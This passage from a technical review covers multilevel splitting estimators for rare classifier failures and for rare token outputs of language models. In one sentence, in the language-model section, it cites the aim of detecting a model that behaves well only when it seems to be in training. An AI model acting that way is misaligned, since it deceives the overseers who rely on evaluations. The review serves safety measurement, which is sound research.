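Poor mixing doesn't bias the splitting estimate if the user fixes the levels, step sizes and number of moves in advance and moves every particle at every level. Rousset (2021), in *On Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) strategies for Target Distributions*, proves this for a family of such methods. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) warns that existing implementations for continuous-time processes are generally biased, but this doesn't apply to noisy images, which do not evolve in time.

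AMLS sets its levels from the same particles it then counts, so this proof doesn't cover it. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* has a proof that covers adaptive levels, but it assumes ideal moves and a version of the algorithm that sets the level at the highest discarded score and counts only the particles above it.

Webb and colleagues use the lowest surviving score instead and count its particle as a survivor. This difference of one particle causes a small bias. Let m = ρN be the number of survivors and U the true chance that a random input reaches the first level. The rest of the run estimates p/U, and the average of 1/U is N/(m − 1). Multiplying by the recorded share, m/N, gives an average estimate of

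p × m/(m − 1).

Recording m/N, where N is the number of particles and m = ρN, inflates the average estimate by a factor of m/(m − 1) at every level except the last. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, the average is 5% or 6% too high with 1,000 particles, about 20% too high with 300, and 32 to 64 times the true value with 20. Early analyses of adaptive levels found a similar bias, of order 1/N. Recording (m − 1)/N instead at every level except the last removes the bias.

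In practice, the moves are imperfect and add a bias that no such correction removes. Rousset names two causes, both present in AMLS. The algorithm tunes its step sizes to the current particles, and it moves particles only when it has discarded others. The bias disappears as the population grows, or as the moves become perfect. Cérou and Guyader prove convergence for large populations if the score has a continuous, positive density at each level. Neither result gives the size of the bias for a particular network and value of M.

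Rousset recommends the precaution described earlier for the smooth method, which is to run it a second time with the stored settings and new particles. If the adaptive and fixed versions give different averages over many runs, the adaptation is probably biasing the estimates.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that adaptive splitting is exactly unbiased for random paths, such as the path of a molecule. The algorithm can copy a path up to the point where it crosses a level and simulate a new continuation from there. An image has no continuation to simulate, so the theorem doesn't apply to classifiers. But the paper's experiments show how badly an unbiased estimator can behave.

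### Particles that move too little

If copies stay close to their parents, the levels rise too slowly. AMLS records a share of 0.1 even when the new level is only about three times as rare as the old one. If this happened at every level after the first, a run would need eleven levels instead of six to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and it would return an estimate of 10⁻¹¹.

The usual sign of a wrong estimate is that it rises when the user doubles M, as in the MNIST tests described earlier. The user can check for this by making about 20 runs at each of M, 2M and 4M and comparing the averages. A rise larger than the random error means M was too small.

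Cérou, Del Moral and colleagues (2008), in *Rare event simulation for a static distribution*, suggest repeating the moves until 90% or 95% of the particles have accepted at least one. At an acceptance rate of 23.4%, this takes about 9 to 12 proposals, while Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 on MNIST. The rule detects particles that haven't moved, but it misses those that have taken one small step and are still nearly identical to the particles they were copied from.

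The distance between copies of the same particle is more informative, and measuring it requires no network calls. For Gaussian noise on 3,072 pixel values, two independent particles are typically about 78 units apart. If copies are only 40 units apart after their moves, their correlation is still about 0.74. A large distance doesn't guarantee good mixing, though, because particles can spread out in directions that barely affect the score.

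### Particles with few ancestors

You can trace ancestry by numbering the first N particles and giving each copy its parent's number. Some loss of ancestors is normal, even with ideal moves. With such moves, 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the survivors of the first level have 100 ancestors. The survivors of the second level have about 63, because roughly 37% of those 100 ancestors have no descendant that reaches it. About 27 ancestors remain after six levels and 11 after sixteen.

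The number of distinct ancestors falls faster when copies stay close together, because whole families then survive or disappear at once. Three ancestors after six levels would therefore be a warning. Bréhier and colleagues show a run in which all 20 final particles came from two ancestors.

Having few ancestors does no harm if the moves are ideal, because the descendants are then as good as new draws. With poor moves, a thousand particles descended from three ancestors may have explored only three small neighbourhoods. More moves make particles that share an ancestor less alike, and a larger population keeps descendants of more ancestors.

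### A failure region that the particles abandon

AMLS keeps the inputs with the highest scores now, which are not always the ones most likely to fail later. Suppose a noisy image can fail in two ways. Type A inputs approach failure gradually, while type B inputs have low scores until they are close to failing. The moves are too small to turn one type into the other.

| Chance that a random input | Type A | Type B |
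|---|---|---|
| is of this type and reaches the first level | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| is of this type and fails | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |

The failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from type B. But among 1,000 first draws, on average only 0.1 are type B inputs that reach the first level. About 90% of runs have none, and they return roughly 10⁻⁸, a thousand times too low. Most of the other runs have exactly one, so they estimate that type B inputs reaching the first level make up a thousandth of all inputs, when the true share is a ten-thousandth. These runs return about 10⁻⁴ on average, ten times too high. With fixed levels, the average over all runs is correct, although hardly any single run is close to it.

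Ten runs have a 37% chance of containing no type B particle. The analyst would then see ten estimates near 10⁻⁸, with a standard error of about 9% and no sign of a problem. Doubling M wouldn't help if the moves can't cross between types. A population of 50,000 would reduce the chance of missing type B to 0.7%.

Simple Monte Carlo would also expose this error. With 1,000 moves per level, a run that returns 10⁻⁸ makes 8 million network calls. An extra 800,000 independent draws would contain eight failures on average. It is therefore worth using some of the network calls for independent draws, even when the AMLS estimate implies that failures are far too rare to find this way.

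Bréhier and colleagues measured a similar effect on random paths that could reach their target through an upper or a lower channel. They used 100 particles and made two million runs with each of two scores. When the score was the horizontal position, 98% of the runs that reached the target used only the lower channel, and their average estimate was 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fewer than one in a thousand used only the upper channel, but their average estimate was 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,000 times as large.

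When the score was the distance from the starting point, the successful runs split almost evenly between the channels. The overall average was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and much more stable, so a typical run with the first score gave about a third of the right answer. Bréhier and colleagues conclude that a good score keeps the channels' relative likelihood roughly constant as the level rises. The score in the two-type example does not do this for the two types, because type B makes up 0.1% of the inputs at the first level and 99.9% of the failures. The review *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, by Cérou, Guyader and Rousset (2019), discusses how the choice of score affects the variance.

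Bréhier and colleagues recommend trying several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. For a classifier, one way to do this is to run AMLS separately for each wrong class, using that class's logit minus the correct class's logit as the score. The usual score depends only on the closest wrong class, so AMLS may discard samples that would have led to a class whose logit rises late. The failure probability must lie between the largest of the separate probabilities and their sum.

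Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, compare missed failure regions to local optima that trap an optimisation algorithm. They borrow niching, a technique from evolutionary algorithms that keeps groups of samples around several optima at once. Their method then fits a mixture of distributions to the failures it finds and uses the mixture for importance sampling. It avoided the errors of existing methods on several test problems with more than one failure region. It needs no gradients, so it could serve as a second method for estimating a classifier's failure probability, but they developed it for engineering models.

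### Ties and stalled levels

Tied scores can bias the estimate if the code assumes that the share of particles reaching each level always equals the target share, ρ. Suppose a level is meant for the top 100 of 1,000 particles, but 400 reach it because many of them have the same score. Webb and colleagues' algorithm counts the particles and records the correct share, 0.4. Code that assumes the share is ρ would record 0.1 and make the estimate four times too low.

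Bréhier and colleagues deliberately introduced a similar mistake by discarding exactly one particle at a time, even when several tied for the lowest score. Their faulty version estimated a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ as 1.4 × 10⁻¹². At a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, the same mistake only halved the estimate, so a test on more common failures might not show how serious it is.

Cérou and Guyader break ties by giving each particle an extra random number. If the algorithm treats this number as part of the particle, redraws it with each proposal and includes it in the level, the run can progress even where the score is flat. But the number doesn't show which particles are closer to failure, so the moves still reach higher scores only by chance.

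Ties are easy to see if the program prints every level and recorded share. A share well above ρ before the last level means scores have tied, and an unchanged level means the run has stalled. Since P_min can't end a stalled run, the program also needs a limit on the number of rounds.

### What a zero means

AMLS returns zero when its running estimate falls below P_min. The true failure probability may still be much higher if the particles mixed badly or missed a region.

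| Possible reason for a zero | Levels | Moves | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input fails | Approach a maximum below zero | Accepted if the steps shrink | Try a verifier |
| Failures are rarer than P_min | Still rising steadily | Accepted | Lower P_min if such rare failures matter |
| The sampler is stuck | Hardly rising | Mostly rejected | Increase M or change the move |

The first and third cases can look alike because large steps also fail near a maximum score, where little space is left above the level. An attack can sometimes distinguish them by finding a failing input, but if it finds none, either case is still possible.

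Versions with fixed levels can also return zero when no particle reaches the next level. With 100 independent particles and a 2.7% chance of reaching it, this happens in about 6% of runs. The zeros must stay in the average, because removing them would make it too high. In the two-channel experiment, the better score gave zero in 19% to 38% of runs, depending on how rare the event was, so frequent zeros don't necessarily mean that a score is bad. López and Azarbahram's algorithm also returns zero when it runs out of computation. A program should report that case separately, because we can't infer anything about the failure probability from it.

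### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Close agreement between runs shows that the estimates have low variance, but they can still be biased, because every run uses the same score, moves and number of particles and may make the same mistake.

Even an unbiased estimator usually gives answers below the truth if its distribution is skewed. Multiplying many random factors tends to produce such a distribution, with many low values and a few very high ones. Bréhier and colleagues describe the limit for the version that replaces one particle at a time with ideal moves. If N grows and the failure probability shrinks so that ln(1/p)/N stays at σ², the estimate divided by the true value approaches

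exp(σZ − σ²/2),

where Z is a standard normal number. Its average is one, but its median is exp(−σ²/2), which is always lower. The table follows from this formula.

| Relative error of one run | Median estimate as a share of the truth | Chance that a run is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.97 | 55% |
| 100% | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1,000% | 0.10 | 86% |

The skew is negligible for a well-run AMLS estimate and severe for a poor one. A set of runs that misses the rare high values will underestimate both the mean and the variance, so its error bars will be too narrow. In the two-channel experiment with horizontal position as the score, the largest 1,000 of six million estimates accounted for about three quarters of the average. At the rarest setting, the confidence intervals for the different scores did not overlap even after six million runs with each. An unusually high estimate may therefore be the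 most informative one, and an analyst shouldn't discard it as an outlier.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend many runs with few particles each, which are easy to spread over several machines. This advice relies on their proof that the estimates are unbiased for random paths. For classifiers, averaging these runs would preserve any bias that comes from having few particles.

### A checking procedure

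The checks below begin with errors in the code and end with regions that the sampler may never have reached.

1. **Use a score with a known answer.** Replace the network with the linear score u·x − τ, and keep the same number of pixels and the same settings. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, 100 runs with 1,000 particles give an average with a standard error of about 2.3%, which is enough to detect most mistakes in the code. Then try the larger of u·x − 5.6 and 10(v·x − 4.3), where v is a direction at right angles to u. The true answer is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, but a sampler that only follows u will return about 10⁻⁸.
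2. **Compare with simple Monte Carlo at a larger ε.** Choose a noise size at which the network fails about once in 100,000 draws. Ten million draws then give a relative error of 10%. If AMLS agrees, reduce ε in steps and look for sudden changes. Run some plain draws at the final ε as well.
3. **Double M, then double N.** Change one at a time, so that the cause of any difference is clear. An average that rises with M suggests poor mixing. One that falls steadily as N grows suggests the counting bias described above, and occasional much higher estimates at a larger N suggest a missed region.
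4. **Repeat the run independently.** Make at least 20 runs, each with new first draws, and examine every estimate as well as the average. Then repeat them with fixed levels and step sizes.
5. **Use a second method.** This could be gradient-guided splitting, importance sampling or AMLS with another score. If the results differ by more than their random errors, investigate the higher one first, because poor mixing and missed regions usually make estimates too low.
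6. **Attack the network directly.** Start from many random points, target each wrong class, and compare the failures with those from AMLS. Suppose AMLS returns 10⁻¹², but an attack finds a failure only 5 standard units from the clean image. A flat boundary there would imply a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so either the region is very narrow or AMLS missed it. Importance sampling around the new failure can help to decide which.

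A network can pass all six checks and still have a failure region that none of the methods reached. The checks make a large error less likely, but they don't make the estimate an upper bound.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the estimate and judge how far to trust it. A published result should therefore include:

- the trained network and its arithmetic precision, the image and its correct label, and the input distribution with its ε,
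- the score, N, ρ, M, P_min, the type of move and the rule for tuning its step size,
- the estimate and random seed from every run, including zeros, with the average, standard error and total network calls,
- the threshold, recorded share, acceptance rate and number of ancestors at each level,
- the result of every check, and a list of any that the analyst skipped,
- a sample of the failing inputs, which anyone can test without trusting the sampler.

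If every run returns zero, the analyst should report P_min, the highest level reached, and an upper bound from simple Monte Carlo. For example, the analyst could write that AMLS found no failures before its estimate fell below 10⁻¹², and that 800,000 independent draws without a failure put the failure probability below 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. The runs do not justify reporting that the failure probability is zero or less than 10⁻¹².

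## From single images to the failure rate of a model in use

The methods described so far estimate the failure probability around one image. A classifier in use processes many images, and its overall failure rate is the average of their failure probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of image occurs.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define this average by drawing a random image, adding random noise and checking the network's label against the correct one. A noisy copy counts as a failure if the network mislabels it, even if the network also mislabels the clean image.

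### The weakest images set the average

Suppose a test set has 100 images. Ninety-nine have a failure probability of 10⁻¹² and one has a failure probability of 10⁻². The average is

(99 × 10⁻¹² + 10⁻²) / 100 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The 99 robust images contribute about a hundred-millionth of the average failure probability. If we overestimated all of their failure probabilities by a factor of a thousand, it would rise by only 0.001%.

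Simple Monte Carlo can estimate this average to within about 10% with a million draws, each a noisy copy of a randomly chosen image. AMLS with 1,000 particles and 100 moves per level would need about 1.2 million network calls for each robust image, or 119 million for all 99, and the results would not visibly change the average.

Wang and colleagues relied on the same effect. They found that one noisy copy per image was often enough, because the errors for individual images cancel in the average and the robust images hardly affect it. With one copy of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the relative error is 10% or less for averages of at least 1%. The averages they reported for this test set ranged from 7.6% to 42.4%, so they did not need splitting. Their paper describes only simple Monte Carlo and a variant for small test sets, although Zhao lists it as using AMLS for the individual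 images. The variant, which makes more draws for images whose results vary most, reduced the error somewhat but gave no noticeable advantage on larger test sets.

### The images nobody tested

The test images are also a sample. If one image in 100 is weak, a test set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no weak images. In the example above, the calculated average would then be 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁴, however accurately AMLS estimated each image's failure probability.

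A larger test set reduces this problem but can't remove it. If none of 10,000 independently chosen images is weak, we can be 95% confident only that at most 0.03% of all images are weak. If 0.03% are weak and the network always fails on them, its overall failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, even if every tested image has a failure probability below 10⁻¹². Without further assumptions, showing that the overall rate is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion different images.

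Splitting is therefore more useful for questions about particular images. A camera above a factory belt may see nearly the same scene all day, so the failure probability around that scene matters more than an average over other scenes. A safety rule may also require every image on a fixed list to meet a limit, regardless of the average.

Splitting can also rank images that all look perfect under simple Monte Carlo. Wang and colleagues measured the robustness of each CIFAR-10 test image for two networks, one trained on noisy images and one on images from the PGD attack. For each network, more than 80% of the images had a measured robustness of 100%. Some of those images may fail once in 100,000 noisy copies and others once in a trillion. If every image in a test set is this robust, simple Monte Carlo estimates a failure rate of zero for all of them, but AMLS can still show which image is most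 likely to fail.

### From one use to many

If the failure rate per use is R, the expected number of failures in n uses is nR. Suppose a network in a car processes 30 frames a second and fails on one frame in a billion. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, processes 1.08 billion frames daily, so we expect about 1.1 failed frames a day.

This expected number is correct even if failures are correlated, as long as R is correct. The chance of at least one failure, however, depends on the correlation. The formula 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ gives 66% for the fleet on any one day, but it assumes that frames fail independently. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and dirt on a lens stays there, so failures can cluster. If every failure lasted 100 seconds, or 3,000 frames, the fleet would have the same number of failed frames in the long run, but they would arrive as one episode every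 seven or eight years.

Long failure episodes are much more dangerous for a system that relies on repeated checks. Suppose the car acts on an object only after three frames in a row agree. If failures were independent, the chance that three given frames all fail would be 10⁻²⁷. If failures come in 100-second episodes, that chance is close to 10⁻⁹, so the extra frames provide almost no protection. A second camera also provides almost none if it fails in the same conditions as the first.

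Repeating a measurement helps only if the noise, not the scene, causes the failure. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the attack-trained network got almost all the noisy copies of an image right or almost all of them wrong. The noise-trained network had mixed results on many more images. After a failure, a second photograph of the same scene would usually fail again on the attack-trained network but might succeed on the noise-trained one.

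Zhao argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so an estimate for the network has to be combined with information about the system's backups and the ways its parts can fail together. The right measure also depends on the system. For flight control software it is failures per hour, while for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system it is the chance of failure each time the system is needed. Zhao considers it an open problem to find a rigorous way of converting an estimate for the network into such a measure.

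### When the real noise is different

The fleet calculation also assumes that the noise on the road matches the noise in the test. Small differences matter more when failures are rare. For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ means the boundary is six standard deviations away. If the real noise is 10% stronger, the boundary is 5.45 standard deviations away and failures are 25 times as common. The fleet would then have about 27 failed frames a day instead of one.

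Blur and changes in lighting differ from pixel noise in kind as well as strength. Independent changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel, while a change in lighting moves all the pixels together. For example, a linear score might give each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values the same weight w. Uniform noise of size 0.03 typically shifts this score by about 0.96w, while making every pixel brighter by 0.03 shifts it by 92w, nearly a hundred times as far. But if half the weights were w and the other half −w, brightening the image would not change the score, and the noise would have the same effect as before. We can therefore learn almost nothing about failures under lighting changes from a failure probability measured under pixel noise.

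Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so its effect depends on the detail in the picture. Real sensor noise varies in strength with the brightness of the scene, and a defective pixel is wrong in every frame.

Some of these disturbances are easier to test than pixel noise. A uniform change in brightness has only one parameter, so a thousand evenly spaced values cover its range well without splitting. For a mixture of disturbances, a particle can be the list of random numbers that generates the brightness, blur and sensor noise. AMLS then works as before, if the simulated disturbances resemble the real ones. The two methods in Zhao's guide that handle changes such as rotation and translation both use simple Monte Carlo.

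Wang and colleagues argue that the noise used in training doesn't have to match the real noise exactly, as long as it covers every disturbance that matters. On MNIST, a network trained with Cauchy noise, which occasionally takes very large values, did reasonably well under uniform noise. This result is encouraging for training, but it doesn't justify using one noise distribution to estimate a rare failure rate under another.

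### What researchers measure now

Most papers in this field still don't use splitting. Zhao's 2025 guide lists 15 papers that measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network's answer stays the same under random changes to its input. Not counting Wang and colleagues' work, four of them use splitting or the related gradient-guided method. One of the four applies AMLS to explanations of a classifier's decisions, counting a wrong explanation as a failure. According to the guide, there was no benchmark for comparing estimators.

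*PRBench*, from November 2025, compares training methods instead. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models with 13 methods, using seven datasets and ten network architectures, and made 100 simple Monte Carlo draws for each test image. If an image has no failures in 100 draws, its failure probability could still be as high as 3%. An average over 10,000 images uses a million draws, so it can resolve failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴ at best. That limit is higher if a handful of images cause most of the failures.

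They also report the share of images whose failure probability is at most 1%. With 100 draws, an image passes if at most one draw fails, so an image with a true failure probability of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

Their main finding is that training against attacks improves robustness to noise more than training on noise does. They suggest, as a deliberately bold hypothesis, that separate methods may be largely unnecessary in practice. However, their averages leave out images that the network mislabels without noise, and attack training causes more of those mistakes. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. The last two columns are the first column multiplied by the second and by the third, respectively. They give the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both with and without noise.

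| Training | Correct without noise | Still correct, size 0.03 | Still correct, size 0.1 | Share of all images, size 0.03 | Share of all images, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| PGD attack | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 96.54% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
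| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training that looks for the images that change the network's output probabilities most. AT-PR trains on failing images that lie in the middle of large failing regions.

At size 0.03, AT-PR is best if we count only images the model classified correctly to begin with, but training on noise is best if we count all images, and PGD is worst. At size 0.1, the attack-based methods do best by both measures.

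The lead at size 0.1 may come from the strength of the training noise, which was only about 0.03. Wang and colleagues used a different pixel scale, on which their noise of size 0.5 corresponds to about 0.1 here. At that size, a network trained on equally strong noise was right on 89.9% of noisy test images, compared with 86.1% for PGD training and 76.0% for a network trained on noise less than a third as strong. When the strength of the real noise is known, training on noise of that strength may therefore work better than PGD training, and in PRBench training on noise took a tenth of the time.

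The benchmark also reports how much better each network does on its training images than on new ones. For PGD training at size 0.03, the difference is 11.4 percentage points. This can't be a difference in the robustness figures above, because adding 11.4 points to 99.63% gives more than 100%. It would make sense if the benchmark also counted images that the network mislabelled without noise. Either way, a failure rate measured on training images would be too low for new images.

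### Training for a lower failure probability

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) uses ideas from rare-event sampling during training. The method starts from the distribution of noisy images and gives more weight to those on which the network has a high loss, much as gradient-guided splitting favours inputs near failure. It generates training images with Langevin steps and uses importance weights to reduce the influence of the most extreme ones.

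The method had the highest robustness to noise in all the paper's main comparisons. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 95.53% at noise size 0.1 and 80.62% at size 0.2, compared with 95.26% and 77.03% for PGD training. Its accuracy under the PGD attack was lower, at 32.53% compared with 45.80% for PGD training. The 95.53% score is higher than the network's 82.44% accuracy on clean images, so these averages too seem to leave out images that the network misclassified before noise was added.

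The evidence that the importance weights help is weak. The weight of an image with loss f is proportional to exp(−0.001f), so even a loss of 10 reduces it by only 1%. Yet removing the weights lowered robustness on CIFAR-100 from 67.12% to 63.98% for the larger network at size 0.2. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a more plausible cause of this drop than such a small change in the weights. If runs vary by three percentage points, many of the method's leads over its competitors are too small to show that it is better.

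The theory behind the method gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but it is too loose for rare failures. In simple terms, the bound is the average loss over noisy copies divided by the smallest loss that any failing input can have. On a failing input, the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% on every noisy copy never fails, but with this minimum loss, the bound on its failure probability is 0.14%.

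Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also measured robustness with 100 simple Monte Carlo draws per image. If training reduced an image's failure probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, their test would almost certainly record no failures before or after. AMLS could measure that improvement, but neither the benchmark nor the new training method has used it.

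## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model reads a text and computes a logit for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary that it could write next. Choosing the next token is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of classes, and we can ask how often a random text would make the model choose a particular token.

AMLS has to be adapted for text because its moves rely on small steps. In an image, a pixel can become 1% brighter, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces a whole token, which can raise or lower the score a lot. Gradients are also less useful for text, because they describe the effect of a tiny change in the input and so give only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing a token.

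### The chance of a single token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the task for models that always write the token with the highest logit. For a target token t and a random text x, they want to know the probability that

z_t(x) > z_j(x) for every other token j.

The same text always produces the same token, so all the randomness comes from the input, as it does with noisy images.

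They give two reasons to care about outputs too rare to appear in training. A model may receive far more inputs in use than in training, and people may choose inputs that provoke these outputs. They also hope to detect a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. This would require an input distribution that gives non-zero probability to every text the model might receive in use.

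Their experiments are much simpler. They used three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew the inputs from eight distributions over texts of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code, or English or Spanish words. Each token is drawn independently, so the texts are mostly nonsense.

To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) texts from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With hexadecimal texts, the two- and four-layer models had only 159 and 135 tokens in that range, so they used them all. Each estimator was allowed about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Even a token with probability 10⁻⁵, the top of the range, has only a 48% chance of appearing at least once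 in that many simple Monte Carlo samples.

### Searching over texts

Two of their estimators use importance sampling. The first keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each one appears. At position i, it draws token x with probability

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) exp(s_i(x)/T),

where p_i is the original distribution, s_i(x) is the average gradient of the target's logit for that token, and T controls the strength of the change. With T = 1, a token that seems to add 2 to the target's logit becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to one that adds nothing. This works badly when tokens act together, for example if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match.

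The second estimator samples whole texts from a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(z_t(x)/T). Its Markov chain picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new text. The weight of each text is Z exp(−z_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(z_t(x)/T) over the input distribution. Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same samples. (Their pseudocode prints the reciprocal of the weight by mistake.)

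Both estimators return zero unless they find a text that produces the target. As an extreme example, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

### Recombining activations

Their third estimator avoids the search by working with activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Each of these models reduces the text to 512 activations, which a fixed matrix turns into logits in the last step. The method records these activations for 65,536 random texts and whitens them, transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one.

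The method then finds the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. This is the most probable failure point from reliability engineering, applied to activations. The method splits each activation into a component along that direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial activations that produce the target. Sorting the components avoids checking every pair.

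At best, the number of texts needed falls from about 1/p to 1/√p, or from 100 million to 10,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁸. This gain requires the two parts to be independent and to contribute about equally to the output. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. Recombination would pair 1 with a square of 0, which can never occur.

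In Wu and Hilton's results, both importance sampling methods beat recombination on average. The method that samples tokens independently did best on the one-layer model, and the method that uses a Markov chain did best on the two larger models. However, before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. The formula also replaced estimates of zero with positive numbers, and it can't be fitted when the true probabilities are unknown.

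### Splitting among activations

Activations are continuous, so small moves are possible again. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) therefore runs AMLS on the final layer's activations.

1. Run the model on 65,536 random texts, record the final-layer activations and whiten them.
2. Describe the whitened activations with a simple distribution, in which each of the 512 coordinates independently follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. This resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. A value above 5 has a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 3 in 10 million for a standard normal distribution.
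3. Run AMLS with a survival fraction of 0.4, starting from 2,000 particles drawn from the recorded activations. The score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit.
4. At each level, give every particle 900 Langevin moves. Tune the step size during the first 126 moves, aiming to accept 57% of proposals, then keep it fixed.

The gradient in these Langevin moves comes only from the fitted distribution, so it has a simple formula and needs no backward pass through the model. It pulls particles back towards typical activations, and only the levels drive the population towards the target. In the method of Tit and colleagues, by contrast, the gradient pushed images towards failure.

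When 40% of the particles survive each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 41 million evaluations of the last layer. On the two-layer model, a typical estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for recombination and 72 and 132 seconds for the two importance sampling methods.

Parulekar and Liu used the same models, input distributions and reference values as Wu and Hilton. They chose their settings using only four of the eight distributions, with more common target tokens. They fixed a bug in the recombination code and scored all the estimates without adjusting them. This time importance sampling came last, because it often gave an estimate of zero.

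Recombination usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. In the ten combinations of model and distribution examined more closely, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the error was 0.7 to 3.1 for splitting and 0.6 to 1.8 for recombination. A standard deviation of 0.7 corresponds to a factor of five, and 3.1 to a factor of more than a thousand.

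Repeating a run would not reveal these errors, because five runs on the same token gave nearly the same estimate. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance.

### How the scoring changes the winner

Suppose two target tokens each have a true probability of 10⁻⁷. Recombination estimates 2 × 10⁻⁶ for both, while splitting estimates 10⁻⁶ for one and 10⁻⁸ for the other. Which method did better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

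Parulekar and Liu make this choice explicit in their loss function. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The user raises α to penalise underestimates more heavily. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. If we ignore ε and write r for p̂/p, two cases have simple formulas:

- α = 1.5 gives 2(√r + 1/√r − 2), which is the same for an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low.
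- α = 2 gives 1/r + ln r − 1, the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7.

The average losses for the two tokens are then as follows.

| Method | Errors | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Both 20 times too high | 5.39 | 2.05 |
| Splitting | One 10 times too high, one 10 times too low | 2.96 | 4.05 |

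Splitting performs better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but recombination performs better when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because it never underestimates. The experiments showed the same change in ranking.

| Model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
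| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

The near-tie on the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal texts. Without them, the averages at α = 1.5 would be 51.9 for recombination and 19.1 for splitting.

At α = 2, an estimate a million times too high gives a loss of only about 13, so average losses in the thousands must come from enormous underestimates. Even recombination produced some enormous underestimates on the two larger models.

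None of these averages is good. A fixed guess of 10⁻⁷ for every token is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, so its loss at α = 1.5 never exceeds 16.2, which is lower than every average in that half of the table. At α = 2, the loss of a fixed guess of 10⁻⁵ never exceeds 8.2. Fixed guesses have an advantage because they can be chosen knowing that the benchmark includes only tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the estimators aren't given this range. The estimates do contain some information, since recombination beat the best fixed guess in Wu and Hilton's test after they adjusted its estimates to the known answers. But an unadjusted estimate for a single token may not have the right order of magnitude.

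### Why the activation estimates can be wrong

When run on images, AMLS returns failing images that anyone can check. Here it returns activations, and there may be no text that produces them, so the estimate can be positive even if no text in the input distribution leads to the target. Parulekar and Liu start from real activations and keep the particles near typical ones, but that doesn't guarantee that a matching text exists.

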